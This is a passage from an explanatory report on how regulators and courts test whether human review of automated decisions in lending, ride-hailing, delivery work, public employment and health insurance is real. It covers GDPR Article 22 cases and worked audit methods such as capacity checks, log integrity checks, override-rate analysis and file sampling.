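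If nobody took a meaningful part in refusing Visser the loan and no exception applies, the lender has broken the law, even if he would have defaulted. The data protection authority therefore doesn't have to show that he should have got the loan. In this respect, the authority's task is easier than that of an OCC examiner who finds rubber-stamping, because the examiner may have to connect the practice to material financial harm to the bank.

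The Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens asked the Dutch tax office for a plan by 1 December 2025, and replied to it on 23 February 2026 in its *Beoordeling Plan van Aanpak* (2026). It welcomed the plan but objected to the tax office's definition of meaningful intervention, as its *Bijlage 1 bij Brief Beoordeling Plan van Aanpak selectie-instrumenten* explains. The definition relied heavily on whether an employee could judge that the software had been right to select a case. The authority says the employee must also be competent to make the final decision, have all the relevant data and be able to change the outcome. An employee might understand why the software flagged a tax return without knowing enough to decide what the person owes.

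The tax office has to report every month, and the authority planned follow-up checks. But the tax office is doing most of the assessment itself, and aimed to finish assessing the riskiest tools by 31 December 2026, 21 months after the information request. The authority has at least been open about its work. It said it would publish its August letter a month after sending it, whereas bank examiners' demands for correction usually stay confidential.

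### The United Kingdom's revised rules

The UK kept the GDPR when it left the EU, but the *Data (Use and Access) Act 2025* replaced Article 22 with Articles 22A to 22D. These took effect on 5 February 2026, according to *Automated decision-making in a post-DUAA world* (Erskine-Fox, 2026). A British lender can now refuse most loan applications automatically, as long as it tells applicants about the decision and lets them respond, obtain human intervention and contest the result. Stricter limits remain for decisions based on sensitive data, such as health records.

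A British lender therefore has less to gain than a Dutch lender from faking a human review, but it still has an incentive, because these safeguards don't apply when a human is meaningfully involved.

Under the new law, a decision is solely automated if there is "no meaningful human involvement in the taking of the decision". Anyone judging this must consider how far the decision relies on profiling, meaning automated analysis of personal characteristics or behaviour. Ministers can make regulations specifying cases that do or don't count as meaningful involvement, subject to Parliament's approval. The test for the intelligence services is much weaker. Their decisions count as entirely automated only if the process gives no human an "opportunity" to accept, reject or influence them, so a decision could escape that label even if the officer who had the opportunity never opened the file.

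The ICO set out how it reads the general test in draft guidance, *What does the UK GDPR say about ADM?* (2026), where ADM stands for automated decision-making. The reviewer should:

- assess the decision at a point where this can affect the outcome;
- be able to influence the outcome;
- have the discretion and authority to alter the decision;
- have the training to understand the system's logic, limitations and risks;
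- take into account the data and factors behind the decision.

The ICO expects this for every decision about a person, and wants the organisation to record how the human took part. Spot checks are not enough, because unchecked decisions have no human involvement. Oregon accepts sampling for repetitive work, which may be sensible for scanned pages but wouldn't satisfy the ICO for loan refusals. A lender also couldn't satisfy the ICO by showing that a human expert designed the scoring system or that a person typed in Visser's details.

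The ICO (2026) consulted on the draft until 29 May. The law firm Edwin Coe expected a final version later in the year (*AI and recruitment*). It will also inform a statutory code of practice on AI and automated decisions, according to the ICO's *Automated decision-making, including profiling* (2026).

The ICO compared employers' claims about their recruitment software with how they used it. Most of the employers it dealt with thought the software only supported decisions, because hiring managers looked at the scores and chose candidates by hand. *Meaningful human involvement* reports that the evidence pointed to solely automated decisions in practice. According to Chambers' *What does the ICO's warning against automated decision-making mean for AI recruitment*, the ICO concluded that employers would need more safeguards than they seemed to have.

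In the ICO's case study, software rates job candidates green, amber or red. The hiring manager has been trained to review everyone, but he prioritises the greens, looks at some of the ambers and only glances at the reds before rejecting them. He chose the successful candidates himself, but the software in effect rejected the reds. If an investigator asked for examples of careful review, the manager could provide plenty, all from candidates who had done well. An investigator checking a lender would therefore need to ask for the files of applicants who were refused.

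These findings are a reason to be careful with surveys. In one survey cited in the ICO's *Update to automated decision making guidance* (2026), 84% of organisations using AI said they checked automated outputs, and only 2% reported no oversight. Many of the employers in the recruitment inquiry would presumably also have said they checked outputs.

### A proposed change to Article 22

The EU may also relax its rule, though less than the UK has. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed rewriting Article 22 as a list of situations in which solely automated decisions are allowed. The three exceptions would remain, but a lender could treat an automated decision as necessary for a contract even if a human could have made the same decision. Currently, if a human could have made it, critics have a strong argument that automation wasn't necessary. The European Parliament and the member states'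 governments would have to agree to the change.

If it passed, some lenders would probably stop claiming human review and rely on the contract exception. That might be better for Visser than a review in name only, because he could then insist that someone look at his case, and he could tell them about his broken leg.

### Human oversight in the AI Act

The EU's AI Act, by contrast, requires human oversight of high-risk systems, including software that assesses people's creditworthiness or screens job applicants. Some systems in the listed areas are not considered high-risk if they don't materially influence decisions, but this exemption doesn't cover systems that profile people. Visser's lender therefore couldn't take its scoring software outside the Act's high-risk rules by adding a credit officer, though doing so might take it outside Article 22.

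Article 14 requires the company that develops the system to design it so that people can oversee it effectively while it is in use. This includes enabling them to understand its limitations, spot malfunctions, interpret its output correctly, stay aware of automation bias, disregard or reverse its output, and stop it. The developer can build the necessary measures into the product or specify measures for the user to carry out. For most systems, the Act doesn't say how many people must check a result. The main exception is remote biometric identification, such as matching a face in a crowd to a watchlist, where at least two competent people must generally confirm a match separately before anyone acts on it.

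Article 26 requires the deployer, in this case the lender, to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. The lender must also follow the developer's instructions, monitor the system, and generally keep the logs under its control for at least six months.

An investigator could use the two articles together. If the developer's instructions say that a reviewer needs ten minutes per refusal and access to bank statements, and the lender provides 90 seconds and no statements, the lender has a problem under Article 26. If the instructions say only that "a human should review the output", the investigator should look at the developer too. But a lender could satisfy much of Article 26 by appointing a capable officer, and neither article expressly requires that officer to consider every application. Article 22 of the GDPR remains the better tool for finding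 out whether anyone considered Visser's application.

These duties were due to start in August 2026, but the EU postponed them. They now apply from 2 December 2027 to the uses listed in the Act, including credit scoring and recruitment, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in products that EU safety laws already cover. When the lender is a bank, its financial supervisor will normally enforce them. The bank's credit officer may then have to convince two authorities that she reads the files: the financial supervisor, for the AI system, and the data protection authority, for the applicant's data.

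## Data protection cases that tested claimed human review

Disputes over Article 22 of the GDPR often end in a public ruling, whereas bank examiners' findings usually stay confidential. These rulings show what an organisation claimed about its reviewers and why a court or authority believed it or didn't. The most useful comparison is between two Amsterdam rulings on the ride-hailing company Uber, which told both courts that its staff investigated fraud accusations before it dismissed a driver. The first court accepted this in March 2021, and a higher court rejected it in April 2023.

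### Uber and Ola in Amsterdam

Uber had closed four drivers' accounts for alleged fraud. The drivers sued in Amsterdam, where Uber has its European headquarters, to make the company explain its decisions. The GDPR lets people demand meaningful information about the logic behind a solely automated decision. If Uber's staff had made the decisions, the drivers couldn't rely on that right, so Uber had good reason to emphasise its staff's role.

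The law firm De Clercq's *Amsterdam District Court rules on automated decision making Uber* summarises Uber's explanation to the court. Uber said that its software looked for signs of fraud and a specialised team then investigated each signal, using internal protocols and its own experience, to confirm the fraud or rule it out. Uber closed an account only if two members of the team agreed. The court relied on this explanation to rule that there had been meaningful human intervention, so the drivers lost on that point.

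Requiring two people to agree is a sensible procedure and could protect drivers well. If each employee recognises a false accusation half the time and they judge the case separately, both will miss the mistake in only a quarter of cases. If the second employee copies the first one's answer, both will miss it in half of cases, as often as one employee working alone. The district court knew the rule but not how the two employees applied it. A count of their disagreements would have helped, because two people who judge hundreds of accusations separately will sometimes reach different conclusions.

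Uber had not made clear to the court of appeal what qualifications and knowledge the reviewers in Krakow, Poland, had, and the drivers had no opportunity to be heard, according to the trade publication TaxiPoint. Uber also had not given examples of cases in which the team contacted a driver, or figures for how often it did so, according to the case summary in WageIndicator's *April 2023*. The judges concluded that the human involvement was not "much more than a purely symbolic act". They overturned the first ruling on this point, according to Fountain Court, the chambers of a barrister who assisted the drivers.

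Contact with the driver mattered for the same reason it would have in Daan Visser's loan application. Suppose the software flags a driver in Birmingham because he drove nine kilometres on a trip that should have taken five. The employees in Krakow can confirm on a map that he took the longer route, but only he can tell them that the police had closed the road.

The two courts also differed in what they expected Uber to prove. The district court accepted a plausible account that the drivers had not disproved, although the drivers had no way of knowing what happened in an office in Krakow. The court of appeal expected Uber to support the account with facts about its own staff. Uber could easily have provided much of the missing evidence, such as details of the reviewers' training, a few anonymised files, and the number of fraud signals the reviewers had ruled out.

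Uber may have had reasons for withholding this information other than a lack of real review. In October 2023 it was back in the district court, accused of not giving two of the drivers the explanation the appeal judges had ordered. It argued that it needed to protect trade secrets and repeated that human teams had reviewed the decisions, according to the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *Netherlands*. The court ordered Uber to pay €584,000, plus €4,000 for each further day of delay. The appeal judges had already ruled that trade secrets could not justify withholding information relevant to explaining the decisions, according to Eurofound's *Amsterdam Court of Appeal rules Uber violated data protection rights* (2023).

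Another Amsterdam ruling, from April 2021, provides almost no evidence about Uber's human reviewers, even though Uber lost. The court ordered the company to reinstate five British drivers and one Dutch driver whom it had dismissed by solely automated means. IAPP's *Uber should reinstate drivers removed by automated process, court says* reports Uber's reply that it had only just learned of the case and that the court had ruled by default in its absence. The court therefore had no account of human review from Uber to test.

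Drivers for Ola, a rival ride-hailing company, sued at the same time as the Uber drivers. In March 2021 the district court found that Ola had imposed wage penalties on them by automated means. The drivers' lawyer told the UK Human Rights Blog (2021) that, to his knowledge, this was the first time a court had found that workers were subject to automated decisions under Article 22. Ola's case was easier to decide than Uber's on this point because the judges found no human involvement in the penalties and so did not have to assess its quality.

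The appeal rulings of April 2023 went further against both companies. According to Biber (2024), in *Between Humans and Machines*, the processes that the court treated as automated decisions on the two platforms included assigning rides, calculating prices, rating drivers and scoring the probability of fraud. A company could therefore have excellent human review of dismissals and still make automated decisions about how much work each driver gets.

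### Delivery riders in Italy

Italy's data protection authority, the Garante, looked at this kind of decision at two food delivery platforms, Deliveroo and Foodinho, which belongs to the Glovo group. In the summer of 2019 its inspectors visited both companies' Italian offices and examined the systems that managed their riders. Two years later it fined Foodinho €2.6 million and Deliveroo €2.5 million.

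Both companies had support staff whom riders could contact, but the inspectors could see from the systems how much the software decided without staff. Deliveroo's system recorded each rider's location every 12 seconds and kept the routes for six months. It also scored riders on their reliability and on how often they worked at the busiest times. Riders with the best scores could book shifts first, so others had often taken the good shifts before riders with poor scores could book. Foodinho's "excellence score" worked similarly.

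The software opened the booking page later for some riders than for others, so a rider who lost work this way never received a refusal that staff could have reviewed. In the ICO's recruitment case, by contrast, the hiring manager at least glanced at the candidates the software had marked red. An inspector who asked only to see how staff handled riders' complaints could have missed the decision that harmed riders the most.

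The Garante found that neither company had given riders a proper way to have a person intervene, give their side and contest the software's decisions. It did not accept a support desk as sufficient. A support worker who can tell a rider his score but can't change it or give him a shift has no more influence over the outcome than the rider has.

The Garante investigated Foodinho again after a 26-year-old rider died in a road accident in Florence in October 2022. After his death, the platform sent him an automatic message saying it had deactivated his account for breaking its terms. Anyone who had checked the circumstances first would surely have stopped the message. In November 2024 the Garante fined Foodinho €5 million in a case covering more than 35,000 riders. It found that the company was still using software to decide who could book shifts first and who received orders, without the required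 safeguards.

A court in Milan annulled the 2021 fine against Foodinho because of the amount, but Italy's Court of Cassation overturned that ruling in September 2023.

### Advisers with the last word in Austria

Austria's public employment service, the AMS, won its case. Its software, AMAS, used data such as age, gender, education, health, care responsibilities and career history to estimate how likely a job seeker was to find work within a set period. It sorted people into groups with high, medium or low chances, which affected what help they could get. People in the low group could still use 90–95% of the support measures but not the expensive specialised training, according to PPC Land's *Austrian court rules employment algorithm complies with GDPR Article 22*.

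The AMS said the score was only a starting point and its advisers made the decision. Advisers had to discuss the result with the job seeker in an interview and record any disagreement the job seeker had with their assessment. They also had to consider things the software left out, including motivation, debts, addiction and housing. The AMS supported this account with its internal guidelines and the training it had given.

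The data protection authority opened an inquiry on its own initiative and in August 2020 banned the system from January 2021, when advisers would have had to start using it. Its main objection was that no law clearly authorised the processing, but it also disputed the claim about the advisers. According to the high court's judgment, Verwaltungsgerichtshof's *Ro 2021/04/0010-11* (2023), the authority accepted that the guidelines gave advisers the final decision, but considered them internal instructions that did not bind the AMS and that nobody outside it could enforce. The authority also argued that the AMS had shortened its consultations, so advisers might come to adopt the score routinely.

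A lower court, the Federal Administrative Court, sided with the AMS in December 2020. It relied on the guidelines and the training, and saw no reason to treat the decisions as fully automated. It set aside the argument about short consultations because, in its view, the case concerned whether the system was lawful, not whether the AMS made sure that staff used it properly. In auditing terms, the court assessed the design effectiveness of the advisers' review but not its operating effectiveness.

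The high court annulled this judgment on 21 December 2023, two weeks after the SCHUFA ruling had established that a score can itself be the decision. The lower court then had to reassess the case, and on 1 September 2025 it ruled for the AMS again. This time it considered more evidence about how the advisers' role would work:

- A personal interview always came before the assessment.
- Advisers could correct the score, and the software could not overwrite their correction.
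- Each regional office had someone who checked the plausibility of a result when an adviser doubted it.
- Offices tracked how often advisers made corrections, so that managers could step in if an adviser accepted every score.
- Ombudsmen handled complaints from job seekers.

The judges concluded that the advisers' involvement was "not merely formal, but rather substantive". The service's training also presented the score as a second opinion and covered how to avoid bias, according to slides in NEGZ's *KI in der Verwaltung* (2025).

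These are much better safeguards than the ones Uber described. The interview gives an adviser facts that the software doesn't have, and tracking corrections gives managers a chance to notice rubber-stamping. But these safeguards mostly show how review was meant to work. The AMS had only run a voluntary pilot, which began at the end of 2018, and never made the tool compulsory. As in Poland's employment service, advisers might be allowed to override the tool but lack the time or freedom to do so.

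The data protection authority had warned of automation bias, citing expert reports. The court found no indication that advisers would treat the score as decisive despite the guidelines and controls. In Amsterdam, by contrast, Uber lost because there was too little evidence that its reviewers carried out more than a token review. A lack of evidence about what reviewers did in practice could therefore count for or against an organisation, depending on which side the court expected to provide it.

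The two organisations' circumstances could justify treating them differently. Uber had already cut off its drivers' income, so it should have had files showing what its staff did in each case. The AMS was defending a system that had barely begun, and its advisers met the people they assessed. Still, the pilot could have provided better evidence than the guidelines did. The authority's argument would have been much weaker if advisers had corrected 8% of scores and the people whose scores they raised had found work more often than the software predicted, and much stronger if advisers had corrected almost no scores in ten-minute interviews.

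The AMS won the case, but The International's *AMS Wins Legal Battle Over Scrapped Job-Matching Tool* reports that the project is permanently over because the AMS had been obliged to delete the system's data. The court did not allow an ordinary appeal, although Eurofound's *Austrian Court (BVwG) rules Public Employment Service (AMS) Algorithm Complies with GDPR* (2025) notes that the authority could still attempt an extraordinary one.

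### The Dutch fine of 2026

In August 2026 the Dutch data protection authority fined Uber €824,990,000, mainly for deactivating drivers' accounts automatically between 2018 and 2022. The case began in France, where an association complained in 2020 on behalf of more than 170 drivers. The French authority, CNIL, worked with its Dutch counterpart to carry out the checks and analyse the evidence (CNIL, *Automated decisions*, 2026).

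Uber again said that people were involved, and that it had never automated a permanent deactivation, Sterling reports in *Exclusive-Dutch regulator fines Uber $966 million for automating driver suspensions*. It acknowledged temporary suspensions for suspected fraud, which it said were usually brief, but said that a human reviewed each case before the account was permanently closed and that drivers could dispute a suspension. It argued that the fine was disproportionate, pointing out that it had deactivated only 126 drivers in Europe for low ratings in 2021.

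The authority found no human involvement in the decisions it penalised. These included temporary suspensions for suspected fraud or low ratings, and some permanent deactivations for persistently low ratings. Uber and the authority therefore disagree about whether anyone approved the permanent deactivations. Uber's figure of 126 drivers who lost their accounts doesn't settle this, because it doesn't show who made the decisions. It also covers only one year and leaves out the suspensions for suspected fraud. A record of which employee handled each case and what they looked at would be more useful.

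The dispute over temporary suspensions is about whether human review must come before the block. A driver who earns €150 a day loses €450 if Uber blocks him for three days before an employee clears him, and getting his account back does not restore that income. In 2021 the Amsterdam district court found that a temporary block was not serious enough for Article 22 because it had no lasting effect. The data protection authority took a stricter view, and its deputy chair said that these decisions "should have been looked at first by a human being". A company that counts its human reviews should therefore also record whether each one took place before or after the decision took effect.

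The fine was about 1.85% of Uber's worldwide turnover in 2025, a little under half the maximum, according to PPC Land's *Dutch regulator fines Uber 825 million euros over automated driver blocking*. Uber has stopped the practices and has appealed, so a court may still reduce or cancel the fine. There was no final court decision as of October, according to the European Data Protection Board's *Dutch DPA fines Uber EUR 824 990 000 for unlawful automated decision-making*.

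Uber also faces a Dutch class action over decisions for which human review would be harder to claim. The claim, published in de Rechtspraak's *Stichting WIE International v Uber BV en Uber Technologies Inc*, alleges that software sets the pay for each ride and chooses which driver gets the ride, without human intervention. An employee could spend half an hour reviewing a suspected fraud, but staff could not approve every ride in the seconds before a driver has to accept it.

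PPC Land mentions three other decisions from Austria and Germany in 2025 and 2026, on credit scores, the explanation of scores and a solar company's automated credit checks. They show that authorities and courts are enforcing the rules on automated decisions more actively, but a supervisor can learn little from them about how to recognise a human review that exists only on paper.

### Which evidence persuaded

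The disputes over Uber's deactivations and the Austrian system provide the best evidence, because in both the organisation described its reviewers' work in detail and more than one body considered that description.

| Evidence | How courts and authorities treated it |
|---|---|
| A general description of the review | Enough for the Amsterdam district court, but not for the court of appeal |
| A specialised team and a rule that two people must agree | Unconvincing on appeal without the reviewers' qualifications |
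| Guidelines that give staff the final decision | The Austrian authority discounted them, but the Federal Administrative Court gave them weight |
| Training | Helped the AMS, together with its other controls |
| Contact with the person affected | Its absence counted against Uber, and the compulsory interview helped the AMS |
| Power to correct the software, and monitoring of corrections | Helped the AMS |

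Policies and job titles were weak evidence of human review on their own, although the Austrian case shows that a court may accept written rules if training and monitoring support them. Contact with the person affected mattered in both disputes. It is also relatively hard to fake, because the person can say whether the conversation took place. By contrast, the mortgage employees who signed statements in bulk could at least claim to have looked at a file.

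Logs and records of reversals would probably be even more persuasive, but neither organisation won by producing them. The AMS relied more on its arrangements for monitoring corrections than on the corrections themselves, and Uber lost partly because it gave no examples or numbers. If the lender that refused Daan Visser a loan had to defend its credit officer, it would help to have the dates of her calls to applicants and the files in which she changed the result after a call. Those records would still not show how many mistakes she had missed.

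There are very few cases, and several involve Uber. They can't show how common token review is because they aren't a representative sample. The Amsterdam rulings and the Dutch fine came about because drivers who had lost their income sued or complained, with help from lawyers and campaign groups. The Austrian and Italian authorities opened their investigations on their own initiative, but the second Foodinho investigation followed a death reported in the news. The organisations that disguise token review best may also be the least likely to end up in court.

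## Testing claimed review with records, samples and planted errors

The courts that ruled on Uber and the Austrian employment service heard detailed descriptions of human review but almost no measurements of it. An inspector with access to a company's records can take those measurements, starting with the easiest.

Tarn Mutual is an invented travel insurer. Its AI reads each claim for a lost suitcase or a cancelled trip and recommends paying or refusing it. The company handles 1,200 claims a day. It tells its regulator that one of its two reviewers, either Nadia Rahman or Colin Pratt, checks each recommendation before the customer hears anything.

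### How much time a reviewer has

The inspector can do the first calculation before she leaves her office, as a bank examiner can when scoping an examination:

time per decision = (reviewers × working time) ÷ decisions

Rahman and Pratt each work seven hours a day, which gives them a combined 50,400 seconds for 1,200 claims, or 42 seconds per claim. This is the maximum average, because it assumes they spend all their working time reviewing claims.

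To judge whether forty-two seconds per claim is enough, the inspector needs to know how long a proper review takes. She could time experienced claims handlers from another company as they review thirty of Tarn Mutual's claims. If they average four minutes, the daily load of 1,200 claims would take 80 hours, which is work for more than eleven people. Rahman and Pratt could properly review only 210 of those claims.

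Tarn Mutual may have a good explanation. Perhaps 1,000 of the claims are fixed-sum claims for delayed flights, and a reviewer only has to compare two arrival times. If that takes ten seconds per claim, more than three minutes are left for each of the remaining 200. The inspector should therefore ask for the figures by type of claim before she accuses anyone.

The capacity test can show that a company's account of its review is impossible, but it can't confirm that the review happened, because a company with thirty reviewers may have them approve claims without reading them.

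### Cigna's 1.2 seconds

The best-known real figures of this kind come from Cigna, one of the largest health insurers in the United States. Using internal records, the news organisations ProPublica and The Capitol Forum reported in March 2023 that Cigna's doctors had denied more than 300,000 requests for payment over two months of 2022. The doctors spent an average of 1.2 seconds on each, or about 100 hours in total.

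Cigna calls the process PxDx, short for "procedure to diagnosis". Software checks the code for each test or treatment against a list of diagnoses that Cigna accepts as making it necessary. If the codes don't match, a company doctor signs the denial. "We literally click and submit," one former Cigna doctor told the reporters, adding that 50 denials took about ten seconds.

A regulator could have spotted the problem without any timing data. One medical director denied 121,000 claims in January and February 2022, or roughly 3,000 a day over about 40 working days. If she had spent seven hours a day on nothing else, she would have had a little over eight seconds for each claim. These counts were easily available inside the company, because Cigna sent its medical directors a monthly scorecard of the PxDx cases they had cleared.

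Cigna replied that the reporting was full of errors. It said it used PxDx for only about 50 low-cost tests and procedures, always after the patient had received them. It also said that it automatically paid 94% of the claims it processed this way, and that PxDx denials made up less than 1% of all its claims. By its account, the software sorted codes without any algorithm or AI, and medical directors reviewed the claims whose codes didn't match. *Cigna hits back on ProPublica report ‘riddled with factual errors’*, in the trade publication Becker's, adds that these claims went to a physician for individual review, no more than 50 at a time.

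This reply doesn't explain how a doctor reviews a claim in 1.2 seconds. Most of it concerns how little harm the process does, and Cigna may be right about that. Cigna's best argument would be that a doctor could confirm a mismatch between two codes at a glance, without the patient's file, but the doctor would then add almost nothing to the software's check. One of the denials was for a $350 vitamin D test that Nick van Terheyden, a physician, had taken in 2021. A second Cigna doctor upheld the denial on appeal. Seven months after the test, an outside doctor read his medical record and concluded that the test had been necessary.

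Patients sued Cigna in California in July 2023. Cigna's insurance plans promised that a medical director would decide what was medically necessary, and Cigna argued that its doctors did so by using the PxDx algorithm. In its first substantial ruling in the case, *Order Granting in Part and Denying in Part Defendants’ Motion to Dismiss* (2025), the US District Court for the Eastern District of California held that an algorithm's decision doesn't satisfy this promise just because "a medical director pushes the button". It added that doctors who spent 1.2 seconds on a request allegedly couldn't even oversee the algorithm. At this stage, the court generally had to take the patients' allegations as true.

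Three of the six patients lost because they lacked records. Cigna submitted a sworn statement that it sends a separate letter with every PxDx denial and had sent none to these three. The patients suspected that Cigna often hid its use of PxDx but had no evidence, so the court found that PxDx had not processed their claims.

No court has decided whether Cigna's doctors really reviewed anything. In its answer to the lawsuit, Cigna (2025) denied that PxDx is an "algorithm" but admitted using it to determine whether some services were medically necessary. By August 2026, Cigna had handed over nearly 2.1 million pages of documents, according to the *Joint Stipulation and [Proposed] Order to Extend Deadlines* (2026). Lawyers were questioning its staff for this case and a similar one in Connecticut. The patients planned to ask the court in October to let them represent everyone affected, and the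 trial was scheduled for 30 November 2027.

A law that California enacted in September 2024 bars software from denying care as medically unnecessary. A licensed clinician must make that decision after considering the treating provider's recommendation and the patient's history and circumstances, according to the text in AGORA's *California SB 1120* (2024). The law covers reviews before and after treatment, and state officials must check compliance during their periodic on-site surveys of health plans.

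Four states passed laws against AI denials in health insurance in 2025, according to the Kansas Legislative Research Department's *Artificial Intelligence Use in Health Insurance* (2026). Seven more laws followed in 2026, according to Becker's *7 AI health insurance state laws passed in 2026* (2026). Arizona's law requires a medical director to exercise independent medical judgement on each denial, according to Becker's *Arizona passes bill requiring independent review of prior auth, claims denials*. Washington's law, in force since June 2026, also requires annual reporting on denials made with the help of AI, according to the industry group RISE's *AI health insurance laws*.

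California's law lists what the clinician must consider, which strengthens the capacity test because nobody can consider a patient's medical history in 1.2 seconds. But the law sets no minimum time, so an insurer whose doctors take 40 seconds could still defend itself. Several of the other laws only forbid insurers to rely solely on AI, which gives insurers a reason to add a token reviewer, as Article 22 does for European lenders. State insurance laws also generally don't apply to employers that fund their own health plans, and those plans cover most Americans with insurance through work.

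The inspector should ask for productivity targets along with the staffing figures. Rucker and Armstrong (2024), in *A Doctor at Cigna Said Her Bosses Pressured Her*, reported that Cigna tracked every minute its doctors spent on decisions more complex than those PxDx handled. Debby Day, a medical director there for nearly 15 years, said her bosses threatened to fire her unless she worked faster. She had been finding mistakes in the files that nurses prepared for her, such as the wrong body part or the wrong disease. In one case, a nurse had listed a mother as the patient instead of her newborn, who needed an epilepsy evaluation. A reviewer working faster would probably have denied that request and looked more productive.

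### Whether anyone could have changed the log

The next tests rely on Tarn Mutual's log of who approved which claim and when, so the inspector must first check whether she can trust it. She asks who can add, edit or delete entries. If the head of the claims department can do so without leaving a trace, the inspector can rely on the log only if she trusts that person not to have altered it.

She can then compare the log with records that the claims department doesn't control. Suppose the mail server sent a customer a refusal at 9:14 on 3 March, but the log shows Pratt approving it at 9:20. Pratt's review, if there was one, came too late to affect the decision.

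Backdated approvals can leave similar traces. Many databases number their entries in the order they are created. If entry 88,410 is dated 3 March but the entries on either side are dated June, someone probably created it in June. A backup from April would help settle the matter, because it should contain any entry that was really made in March. An approval that Pratt added in June and dated June is much less serious, because it shows that he missed a review but accurately records what he did.

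A company can make its log harder to rewrite by chaining the entries together. A hash function turns any text into a short fingerprint, and changing a single character produces a completely different one. The system computes each entry's fingerprint from the entry itself and the fingerprint before it:

fingerprint(n) = hash(fingerprint(n − 1) + entry(n))

Anyone who alters an entry from March therefore has to recompute every fingerprint from then on. Tarn Mutual's own engineers could do that in minutes, so the chain protects the log only if the company regularly deposits the latest fingerprint with someone outside, such as its auditor. When the inspector recomputes the chain, her result should match the deposited fingerprint.

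This proves that nobody has changed an entry since the deposit, but not that the entry was true when it was made. If Rahman approves a claim without reading it, the chain preserves her false record. The recorded times can also mislead, because a file may stay open while she is away from her desk. And if Tarn Mutual hides the approve button for the first 30 seconds, every review in the log will last at least 30 seconds, whether or not she reads the claim.

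Professional auditors have altered records before an inspection. In June 2019 the accounting firm KPMG agreed to pay $50 million to settle charges by the US Securities and Exchange Commission. Some of its staff had obtained confidential lists of the audits that the firm's regulator, the PCAOB, planned to inspect, and had revised the working papers of finished audits to improve them. An inspector should therefore copy the log before telling the company which claims interest her.

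### What the override rate can show

Tarn Mutual's log shows that Rahman and Pratt overturn 0.3% of the AI's recommendations, or between three and four a day. Since an override rate means little on its own, the inspector also needs the other quantities in this equation:

override rate = error rate × share of errors caught + correct rate × share wrongly overridden

In Tarn Mutual's own tests before launch, 4% of the AI's recommendations were wrong. At that error rate, the AI gets about 48 claims wrong each day and 1,152 right.

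The inspector doesn't know how many of the overrides were themselves mistakes, but she can assume in the reviewers' favor that none were. The last term is then zero, and the share of errors caught is 0.3% ÷ 4% = 7.5%. If some of the overrides were mistakes, the share is lower, so at least 44 of the day's 48 errors get past the reviewers.

The result depends heavily on the error rate:

| The AI's error rate | Most errors that reviewers can be catching, at a 0.3% override rate |
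|---|---|
| 0.3% | 100% |
| 1% | 30% |
| 4% | 7.5% |
| 10% | 3% |

In the first row, the same two reviewers could be perfect and still produce the same log. Tarn Mutual might claim that its AI has improved since launch, and the inspector will need her own estimate of the AI's error rate to check that claim.

A high override rate is no easier to interpret. If Rahman and Pratt overturned 5% of recommendations, they might be catching every error and wrongly overturning about 1% of the correct recommendations, or catching no errors and wrongly overturning 5.2% of the correct ones. An independent reviewer has to decide the overridden claims again to determine which is happening.

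Suppose the regulator demanded an override rate of 4%, to match the error rate. Pratt and Rahman could meet the quota by overturning the decision on every 25th claim without reading any of them. They would catch about two of the day's 48 errors by luck and overturn about 46 correct decisions. The company would then send out 92 wrong decisions a day, up from about 45.

A quota can also discourage staff from overriding an algorithm. NaviHealth, a subsidiary of the insurer UnitedHealth, used an algorithm to predict how many days of rehabilitation an elderly patient would need. According to *No, the UnitedHealth AI-Denial Lawsuit Isn't New. Here's Where It Actually Stands* (Potter, 2026), internal documents set a target for 2023 of keeping patients' stays within 1% of the algorithm's projection, and staff who missed the target risked discipline. Staff under such a rule will rarely depart from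 the algorithm, even when they think it is wrong, so their override rate would be almost no evidence of its accuracy. An inspector should check for targets that encourage or discourage overrides before interpreting the rate.

### How many files to pull

The inspector also wants to know whether Rahman and Pratt skip some claims altogether. Tarn Mutual keeps customers' receipts and medical notes in a separate archive, which records who opened each document. She counts a claim as unreviewed if someone approved it without opening any of its documents. The archive is old and she has to look up one claim at a time, so she takes a sample instead of checking every claim.

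The calculation is the same as for a test of 15 radiologists. If a share p of all claims went unreviewed and she pulls n claims at random:

chance of finding at least one unreviewed claim = 1 − (1 − p)^n

If 1% of the cases claimed as reviewed were not, a random sample of 299 claims would have a just over 95% chance (1 − 0.99^299) of including at least one of them. A sample of 60 would include none more than half the time.

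Suppose she pulls 299 claims and finds documents opened in every one. She can now put an upper limit on how often reviewers skip a claim, though she can't conclude that they never do. If they skip a proportion p of claims, the chance of finding no skipped claims in a sample of n is (1 − p)^n. Setting that chance to 5% gives an upper limit of approximately 3 ÷ n, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is close to −3. Statisticians call this the rule of three. After 299 clean files, she can be 95% confident that no more than about 1% of claims go unreviewed. After 60, she could have ruled out only rates above 5%. Tarn Mutual decides about 300,000 claims a year, so even 1% would mean 3,000 customers whose documents nobody opened.

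Three things can spoil this calculation:

- The list she samples from may be incomplete. If she draws her sample from the review log, a claim that skipped review entirely won't be on it. She should draw it from the list of letters and payments that went out.
- The company may choose the files. The formula assumes that every claim has the same chance of selection, so 299 files from Tarn Mutual's "quality archive" prove nothing about the rest.
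- An unreviewed file may not look like one. If Pratt opens a document and closes it without reading, the inspector will count the claim as reviewed. If half of the unreviewed claims look normal for reasons like this, her chance of finding one falls from 95% to about 78%, and she needs 598 files to restore it.

Appeals provide cases that someone has already decided again, but they are an unreliable substitute for a random sample because people with strong cases are probably more likely to appeal. The lawsuit over naviHealth's algorithm alleges that about 90% of the denials that patients appealed were overturned, and people often repeat this as a 90% error rate. But Potter notes that only about 0.2% of patients appealed. Out of 100,000 denials, that would be 200 appeals and 180 reversals, which would leave the error rate among the other 99,800 unknown. In May 2023 the chair of a House of Representatives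 committee made a more careful inference about Cigna, whose denials of another kind of request were overturned about 80% of the time. According to ProPublica, she told the company that "if these figures are at all illustrative", PxDx was making patients pay for care that their insurance should cover.

The inspector can use her own sample to check the AI's error rate. She adds one claim to make 300 and has independent claims handlers decide them all again, without seeing what the AI recommended or what the reviewers did. The handlers disagree with the AI on 12 claims, or 4%. With a sample this size, the true error rate could reasonably be anywhere from 2.3% to 6.9%. Even at 2.3%, Rahman and Pratt could be catching at most 13% of the errors, so Tarn Mutual can't explain its low override rate by saying the AI has improved.

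The reviewers had corrected one of the 12 errors. This is the most direct evidence so far, but with only 12 errors, the true correction rate could be anywhere from about 2% to 35%. To collect 60 naturally occurring errors, the inspector would need about 1,500 claims, which would take her experts 100 hours to decide at four minutes each.

### Planting errors

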